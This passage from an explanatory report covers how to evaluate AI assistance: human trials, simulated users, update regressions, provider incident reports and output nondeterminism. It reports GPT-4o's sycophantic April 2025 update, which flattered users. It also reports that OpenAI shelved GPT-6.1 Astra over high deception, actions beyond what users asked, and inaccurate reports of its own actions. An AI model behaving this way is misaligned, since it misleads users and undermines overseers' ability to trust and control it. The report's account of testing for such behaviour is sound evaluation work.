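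Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists in the project. They agreed with a panel of five experts 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it, so the AI removed about one error in 19. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence in their own readings better matched their accuracy also gained more, perhaps because using advice well requires knowing when one's judgement is weak. The link with confidence is fragile, because it was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one limited to the 159 radiologists above.

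These were retrospective cases in an experiment, and radiologists may weigh an AI differently once they have worked with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Agreement rates cannot show whether they had learned when the AI was right or had become less careful in checking it. Patient deaths did not change, but deaths depend on so much else that they are a poor test of how well radiologists used the AI.

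### Developers who misjudged the benefit

Asking people whether a system helps them is much cheaper than running a trial, but their answers can be wrong. In Bean and colleagues' trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding what to do.

The best-known measurement of this kind of misjudgement is out of date because it tested the AI tools of early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They knew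 how long each task had taken, but because they did each task only once, they couldn't see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off.

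An experiment makes AI look less useful than it is when developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose AI cuts a developer's time by 10% on half of all tasks and by 60% on the other half, and that every task takes equally long without it. The average saving is 35%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks with the larger saving, the measured average will be only about 27%.

METR concluded that developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than those of a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. The follow-up estimated time savings but did not establish whether developers have become better at judging them. METR still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

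The possible remedies also have drawbacks. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. These would make it harder for developers to avoid working without AI, but would lose the realism of having them work on their own projects. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop them from picking tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might sign up.

### Simulated users

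Many researchers avoid these difficulties by having a language model play the user. *MedPI* (2026) used nine models to generate 7,097 conversations between simulated patients and AI doctors, and had AI judges score them. The paper argues that evaluations with people are too slow to guide day-to-day development and end up as occasional audits.

Bean and colleagues tested this substitute by repeating their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57% of cases and named a relevant condition in 61%, well above the real participants. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. When the simulated score for the course of action was 10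 points higher, the human score was only 2 or 3 points higher, and the simulated and human scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played customers in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The simulators gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would push back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while people compared with one another scored 93. More capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated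 users.

Since the human participants were paid to play a role, real customers might differ from the simulators in further ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap in coding and writing tasks, across 24 simulators. Simulated users can still help find faults, since a chatbot that fails with a clear and patient user will probably fail with a vague one, but success with simulated users is much weaker evidence of how a chatbot will do with real ones.

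### Time, cost and scope

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken all three chatbots. The researchers paid participants only about £2,900 in total. Much of the work went into writing the scenarios and reference answers, which took seven doctors.

Trials with experts cost more per person, and the number of people needed grows quickly as the expected difference shrinks. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

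n = 15.7 × (SD / d)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of individual scores. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) planned a trial to detect a 16-point difference between doctors with and without AI, with a standard deviation of 24 points. This requires 35 doctors per group, which the researchers raised to 42 to allow for dropouts. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about 560 per group.

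Even a large trial tests particular people, tasks and interfaces. The medical students' gains are weak evidence of how much the public would gain, and Breda and colleagues changed the chatbot's accuracy by changing how it asked questions, without changing the model. Findings about how information gets lost may still apply to newer models when the measured percentages no longer do, because a newer model still cannot use a symptom that the user doesn't mention unless it asks about it.

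A company could run a small trial of the expense chatbot by giving employees written claims with known answers. Half the employees would use the chatbot, and half would use only the policy document. With 35 people in each group, the trial would detect only large differences. But the conversations would show which facts employees leave out, and the company could then have the chatbot ask for them.

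## Version changes: experiments and providers' incident reports

What a user learns about where a chatbot fails applies to one version of it. Providers replace models, rewrite the instructions that a product sends with every request, and move requests between servers, often without telling users. Any of these changes can make users' knowledge out of date, even when the new version is more accurate.

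Suppose the finance department keeps 1,000 old expense questions with known answers, and the current chatbot gets 900 of them right. A new version corrects 60 of the 100 errors but gets 40 questions wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, yet 40 of the 900 answers that employees had good reason to trust, or 4.4%, are now wrong. Developers use the term *regression* for a case that an earlier version handled correctly and a later one gets wrong.

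### How a better system can lead to worse decisions

The harm depends on what users do with the answers. Marvin's game pays 4 cents for accepting a right answer and deducts 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. With those payoffs, users would earn the following amounts on the 1,000 questions.

| Which answers employees accept | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $20.00 | $24.00 |
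| Those the old version got right | $36.00 | $28.00 |
| Those the current version gets right | $36.00 | $36.80 |

Employees who accept every answer gain from the update. Those who knew exactly when the old version was right lose $8, because all 40 regressions are among answers they no longer check. The 60 corrections earn them nothing at first, because they still check those answers. Even if they learned exactly when the new version is right, they would earn only 80 cents more than before the update.

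In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this by changing Marvin halfway through a 150-round game. Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for three groups. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, it shrank: for example, a Marvin that had erred on blue squares now erred only on small blue squares. For the third, Marvin began to make errors on objects it had previously got right. Players in this last group did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn a new boundary. The update without new errors raised players' scores.

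The payoffs made this result likely. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the improvement was worth at most 15 cents, less than a player lost by accepting one wrong answer from Marvin. An incompatible update could still be worthwhile if it improved accuracy more, if the penalty for errors were smaller, or if people used the new version long enough to learn its weaknesses.

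### Scoring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility score* of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

For the expense chatbot, C is 860/900, or 95.6%. With accuracies of 90% for the old version and 92% for the new one, the score could be anything from 91.1%, if all 80 of the new version's errors were regressions, to 100%, if none were. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the score would be about 92%, so even a score of 92% would mean that the new version had preserved no more of the old version's successes than would be expected by chance.

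The score treats all regressions alike, but a regression harms users only where they trust the system. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish a *globally compatible* update, which introduces no regressions, from one that is *locally compatible* for a particular user, which introduces none on inputs where that user trusts the system. If employees send every travel question to the finance department anyway, a regression on travel questions does not harm them.

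To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained pairs of classifiers on three prediction tasks, giving the old version 200 examples and the new one 5,000. The table shows averages over 500 repetitions. The AUC again measures discrimination, which here means how well a classifier separates cases with the outcome (such as patients who died) from cases without it.

| Task | Logistic regression: AUC | C | Neural network: AUC | C |
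|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.68 → 0.72 | 72% | 0.59 → 0.73 | 53% |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.72 → 0.77 | 66% | 0.70 → 0.80 | 63% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.68 → 0.77 | 40% | 0.71 → 0.84 | 76% |

Every update improved the AUC, but each also got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old classifier had decided correctly. These figures may exaggerate the problem in practice, since few updates use 25 times as much data as the version they replace. A badly placed threshold could also account for some of the lowest compatibility scores, because the score counts decisions made at a threshold, while the AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases.

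### Comparing two versions on the same cases

A tester also needs to know whether the rise from 90% to 92% could be due to chance. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 1.28 points for the difference, so a gain of 2 points is unremarkable (p = 0.12). But both versions answered the same questions, and the 900 that both got right or both got wrong carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the questions on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally accurate, each of those would be as likely to be a correction as a regression, so with f corrections and b regressions,

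z = (f − b) / √(f + b) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0

This gives p = 0.046, or 0.057 with an exact calculation, so the evidence of an improvement is moderate. If the same gain had come from 30 corrections and 10 regressions, z would be 3.2 and the evidence would be strong. More compatible updates are therefore also easier to evaluate, because they cause fewer regressions for the same gain.

An update can do well on this test and still cause harm. With 40 corrections and 40 regressions, accuracy would stay at 90% and z would be 0, but 4.4% of the previously right answers would now be wrong. The tester should report both counts and read the regressions.

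With a chatbot, some apparent regressions are just variation between runs. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, the old version has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same result on the rest. If testers ran it twice, about 25 answers would change from wrong to right and about 25 from right to wrong, without any update. This comparison shows how many changes to expect from chance, and only regressions beyond that number are evidence that the update broke something.

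### Training a model to keep its successes

Ordinary training takes no account of the previous version. For each example, a classifier incurs a loss of L = −ln q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call *dissonance*:

L_c = L + λD

The penalty D equals the ordinary loss L if the old version got the example right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. If the new model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.51. With λ = 2, the total loss stays at 0.51 for an example that the old version got wrong but triples to 1.53 for one that it got right. Training therefore gives more weight to avoiding regressions than to fixing the old version's errors.

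They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this also copies the old model's mistakes. A stricter form imitates the old model only where it was right. With each kind of penalty, compatibility at first improved with little loss of predictive performance, but further improvements caused larger losses. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary by members of the team, recommends that engineers plot this trade-off before choosing λ. If full compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, they could explain to users how the model has changed.

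*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, because people rely on a system for different things. One test used groups of people, such as husbands and unmarried people, to represent users. Two of the eight variants improved the trade-off by about 10% on average, and three made it worse. Results differed greatly between groups.

Only someone who trains the model can use such a penalty. It also requires a correct label for every example, and much of what a chatbot writes has no single correct answer. A company that uses a provider's chatbot can compare versions on its own questions and delay the switch if the provider still offers the old version.

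### Whether users notice an unannounced change

Users could protect themselves by noticing when a system has changed and checking more of its answers for a while. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice. They asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits using face recognition software. In each of eight searches, the software randomly used a Microsoft model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021 to list similar photographs. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one.

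Participants judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time. When it had changed, 57% said it had, but when it had not, 62% also said it had. They tended to report a change but could not detect one. Nearly every search involved a new portrait, which made the task harder because better results might have come from a better model or an easier face. Chatbot users have the same difficulty when they ask a different question each time.

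The number of results was a useful cue. The old model returned 378 photographs on average and the new one 20, and participants could see the number for both searches when they made their judgement. Yet neither the number of results nor the waiting time, which the researchers had lengthened for some searches, made a detectable difference to their answers. Instead, the more a participant's accuracy ratings for two searches differed, the more likely they were to think that the model had changed.

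These impressions of accuracy had some basis. Without knowing which model was which, participants gave the new one an average of 34 and the old one 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. A difference that shows up over 2,000 searches can still be too small for one person to recognise after only two searches.

Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement in participants' own performance as minimal. Participants found 63% of the true matches in the new model's results and 56% of those in the old model's, with no significant change in how often they picked a wrong photograph. But these percentages cover only the matches that each model listed, and the new model listed more of them (76% of all true matches in a benchmark, compared with 54% for the old model). If the averages can simply be multiplied, the share of all true matches that participants found rose from about 30% to 48%, so an update can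 help people who do not know about it.

In a second study, ten regular users of a Civil War photo website could switch between the two models for two weeks. They knew that one was new but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and valued both for the other 19. They gave conflicting explanations of how the models differed. One user thought the new model was better at matching details such as eyes and ears, while another found the old one better at matching the whole face. One thought the old model was slower, apparently because it returned more photographs, although both took the same time. Amershi and colleagues' guideline that products should tell users when capabilities change is therefore not enough. An announcement would be more useful if it described which cases had become less reliable.

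### A/B tests and staged rollouts

A provider can compare versions across thousands of conversations, far more than a single user can. In an *A/B test*, it gives the new version to a random sample of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. In a *staged rollout*, it releases the update to a small "canary" group first and extends it to more people if nothing goes wrong.

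Both methods can miss faults that affect few requests. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal responses and 10% of faulty ones. A fault in 0.8% of responses raises the complaint rate only from 1.00% to 1.07%. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a provider would need about 300,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. If the fault affects 16% of responses, the complaint rate rises to 2.4% and about 1,300 responses from each version are enough. These figures assume independent responses, so a provider would need more if the faults were concentrated among a few users. If users do not recognise the fault, or if they like it, a larger sample will not help.

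Three incident reports, covering seven faults, show what happened when such checks failed: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| Fault | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o |
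| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | from 4 September | 30 or more | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Some requests to three Claude models |
| Faulty selection of tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 10–18 | Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Claude Code users on the default setting |
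| Lost record of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Limit on response length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Claude Code users of three models |

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

The update to GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT, combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing the user. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

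Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff also talked with the model. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and recorded their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems.

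The fault may even have improved the model's results in the A/B test. The update had introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal, and OpenAI acknowledges that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. If training on them made the model more flattering, a test that relied partly on the same kind of ratings would tend to favour the more flattering model. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial.

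Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these doubts against good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' warning looks valuable in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say in its report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so readers cannot tell how many good updates it would delay by acting on such doubts.

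OpenAI released the model to all users over 24 and 25 April and, after two days of monitoring, concluded that something was wrong. It gives no complaint figures and does not explain how it distinguished these complaints from the usual ones. The fast release probably made the problem easier to notice, since any sudden rise in complaints would coincide with one known change. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but the early users might have liked the model as much as those in the A/B test did.

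OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned an early trial for interested users. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

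### Three bugs behind one model name, August 2025

Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025 came from the systems that run its models. A customer who kept using Sonnet 4, one of its Claude models, could therefore get worse answers even though the model had not changed.

On 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it more frequent. It affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected during the incident. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

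A wrong setting introduced on 25 August corrupted some outputs. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug also affected how Claude selected tokens. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results. A temporary fix from December 2024 for another problem had hidden the bug. Anthropic removed that fix in August, believing it had solved the original problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated details such as which operations had run before.

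Anthropic had been checking changes with benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks and canary groups. It says the benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company had relied too much on noisy tests. A score of 80% on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of 1.8 points, while a fault affecting 0.8% of requests could lower the score by at most 0.8 points. A fault affecting 16% of requests could lower it by almost 13 points, but a benchmark can detect this only if it runs during the hours when that many requests are affected and its questions take the same route as customers' requests.

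User reports were also hard to interpret. Those in early August looked like normal variation, and Anthropic began investigating late in the month only because the reports persisted and became more frequent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the traffic change. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Specific reports were more useful than the total number of complaints because they described particular changes and showed patterns across different uses.

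Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other changes and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also developed tests that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, began checking for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Product changes in Claude Code, spring 2026

The faults of spring 2026 came from Claude Code and two related products. The underlying models had not changed, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

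Anthropic's tests had detected the loss in quality from the earliest change, but they had not measured how much users would mind it. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, because long waits could make the program appear frozen. Internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic judged a worthwhile trade-off. Users disagreed and said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it restored the higher level.

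The change on 26 March was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued to work while losing the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the faulty code along with all the surrounding code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

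On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited most final responses to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these measured abilities that the original tests had not covered, and it showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

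Complaints had started by early March, and Anthropic again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, irregular decline. Anthropic says it could find the faults because people sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Engineers can run a reproducible example with and without a suspected change and compare the results, which they can't do with a complaint that the tool has got worse.

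Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. For every change to Claude Code's instructions, it will run a broad set of tests on each model and measure the effect of each line. Changes that might reduce the quality of answers will also go through gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for some time before wider release.

### Faults that never reach an incident report

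All three reports come from the companies responsible, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in looking honest and competent. Outsiders lack the logs needed to check the explanations. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's executives had first attributed the complaints to deliberate changes that the company had made to reduce waiting times and respond to feedback, and had listed in its public record of updates. Some users suspected that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic denies deliberately making its models worse.

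The size of the decline is also uncertain. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which comes from one test of one change. Another security firm, Veracode, found security flaws in 52% of programming tasks done by Opus 4.7 and 51% of those done by the older Opus 4.1. But Veracode's figures compare models and don't measure whether changes outside the model made a product worse.

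The reports also cover only faults that somebody found, and most of these had symptoms users could notice, such as excessive praise, stray Thai characters or a program that lost track of its task. If an update made the expense chatbot confidently misstate the rules on foreign travel, employees might not notice or complain. The reports explain how particular checks failed, but they can't be used to work out how often such checks fail, because they omit how many updates had faults that the tests caught and how many were released without faults.

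### A release that tests stopped

Tests stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was meant for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

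The decision rested partly on a comparison between versions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. At the time of the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for the behaviour that went wrong, and it used its deception tests mainly to track progress. This time it measured the relevant behaviour and acted on the result, as it had promised after that update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also provides for alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) when the company starts using a model internally.

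OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in stages, but for a different reason. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix security weaknesses before others got access to its hacking abilities. Such a delay protects people from a working model's abilities, and would reveal a regression only if someone looked for one during that time.

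OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached customers, so nobody can check whether the tests accurately predicted how it would have behaved for them. Users may discover the mistake if OpenAI releases a model with a similar fault, but nobody may notice if it holds back a model that would have behaved well.

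## Tests that repeat and reword the same task

Before testers can attribute a changed answer to an update, they need to know how often answers change without one. To find out, they have to give the system the same task several times, and then again in different words. They need to do this even when the temperature is set to zero.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature zero, the model's output involves no random sampling, so the same request should produce the same text. Often it doesn't, because the model's scores change slightly from one request to the next.

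The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The computers that run language models keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results, and every score depends on a huge number of sums.

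That order depends on how busy the server is. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that an employee who repeats a question can therefore get a different answer because of other people's requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes, in a passage Willison quotes, that the main cause of these differences is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. A common earlier explanation was that graphics processors run many calculations at once, which finish in an unpredictable order. The lab shows that this is incomplete, because repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same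 result each time.

#### Only close choices change

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models 50 times in each configuration, in batches of 2 to 16 requests, and measured how much token probabilities varied. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across the four models and four types of processor.

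Nearly all the movement was in probabilities between about 20% and 80%. The softmax formula explains why. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

and a small change in the gap between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Widening the gap by 0.1 therefore raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but one of 99% only to 99.1%. At a temperature of zero, even a shift of 2.5 points matters only if it changes which token comes first.

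Close choices between tokens are rare, but long answers contain many tokens. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one change, and everything after that token could be different. Fu and colleagues therefore expect less variation from models that give short answers or assign a probability near 100% to most of the tokens they choose.

#### How large the effect is

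Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to standard serving software and got 80 different completions, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. After the lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The number format also affects how stable the output is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. In four models, the probability of the top token was roughly 5 to 11 times as unstable in BF16, which has fewer significant digits, as in FP16. Many of the resulting changes in wording are harmless, such as "that" in place of "the".

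Answers can change even when a server handles one request at a time. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so servers usually store the calculations for the part already processed. Reusing them can change the order in which numbers are added. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which an agent used software tools over several turns. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was switched off. Switching it on led the small model Qwen2.5-7B to take a different path than it did with recalculation in 37.4% of tasks. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers compressed the model to four bits per number, as people often do to run a model on their own computer. In a separate test with school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

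A tester who sends one request at a time to an idle server may see steadier answers than customers do, because this removes the variation caused by batching. Answers can still differ if the server reuses stored calculations. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression tests and AI graders among the tools that rely on the false assumption that a fixed prompt at temperature zero has a single output.

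Some serving software now has an optional, slower deterministic mode, but *Same Request, Different Answer* found no such mode in the versions of the two programs it tested. This mode would not be enough to make an agent's run repeatable because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random numbers cannot keep a web page or a database record the same. To replay the run exactly, a tester also has to record what the agent's tools returned.

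### Measuring how far repeated runs agree

Suppose an agent attempts one expense task five times and succeeds in a share p of the runs. One measure of *outcome consistency* is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, because the score measures agreement between runs, not correctness. An agent that succeeds in exactly half of its runs gets the lowest possible score, 0.

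The score depends somewhat on the number of runs. If the true success rate p is 50%, five runs can never split evenly, so the average score is 0.20. In general, K runs add an average of 4p(1 − p)/K to the score from unlimited runs, so a comparison favors an agent tested five times over one tested 20 times.

Two other measures count successes only. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. For a single task with independent runs,

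pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

A test's score is the average over its tasks. The table compares three invented agents that are each right 80% of the time.

| Agent | Accuracy | At least one of 5 runs right | All 5 runs right | Outcome consistency (many runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Always solves half the tasks, solves the rest 60% of the time | 80% | 99% | 54% | 0.52 |
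| Always solves four tasks in five, never solves the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

A buyer therefore cannot work out from average accuracy how often all five runs will be right, only the range it must fall in. If average accuracy is a, pass^k is lowest, at a^k, when every task has the same chance of success, and highest, at a, when each task either always succeeds or always fails. With 80% average accuracy and five runs, pass^k can be anywhere from 33% to 80%.

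The right measure depends on what happens to the failures. A programmer who can run automatic tests on five attempts and keep one that works cares about pass@5. If five employees ask the expense chatbot about the same dinner, all five need the right answer. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success in all k runs because an average measures capability rather than dependability.

Estimating pass^k also takes more runs than it might seem. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent is right in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^5 is 22%. Calculating 0.8^5 instead gives 33%, because raising a noisy estimate to a higher power tends to give a result that is too high.

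#### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. The temperature was never zero, so most of the variation came from sampling. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the average accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model only from 48.5% to 46.5%, but it reduced the share of questions the model answered consistently from 74% to 34%. For a larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, accuracy hardly changed (82.6% and 82.3%), while consistency fell from 96% to 87%.

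Consistent answers could still be wrong. At the lower temperature, the DeepSeek model gave consistent but wrong answers to 33% of the questions, nearly half of those it answered consistently. Repeating a question would have exposed few of those errors. The models are old and mostly small, and Pinhanez and colleagues found much less inconsistency in the larger ones.

### Fifteen agents tested for reliability

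In the broadest comparison of this kind, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, calculating or reading files. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

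Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of ordinary users.
- One call in five to a tool ran into a simulated fault, such as a timeout or an error message, from which the agent could often recover by retrying.
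- Tools returned the same information in a different format, for example "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".

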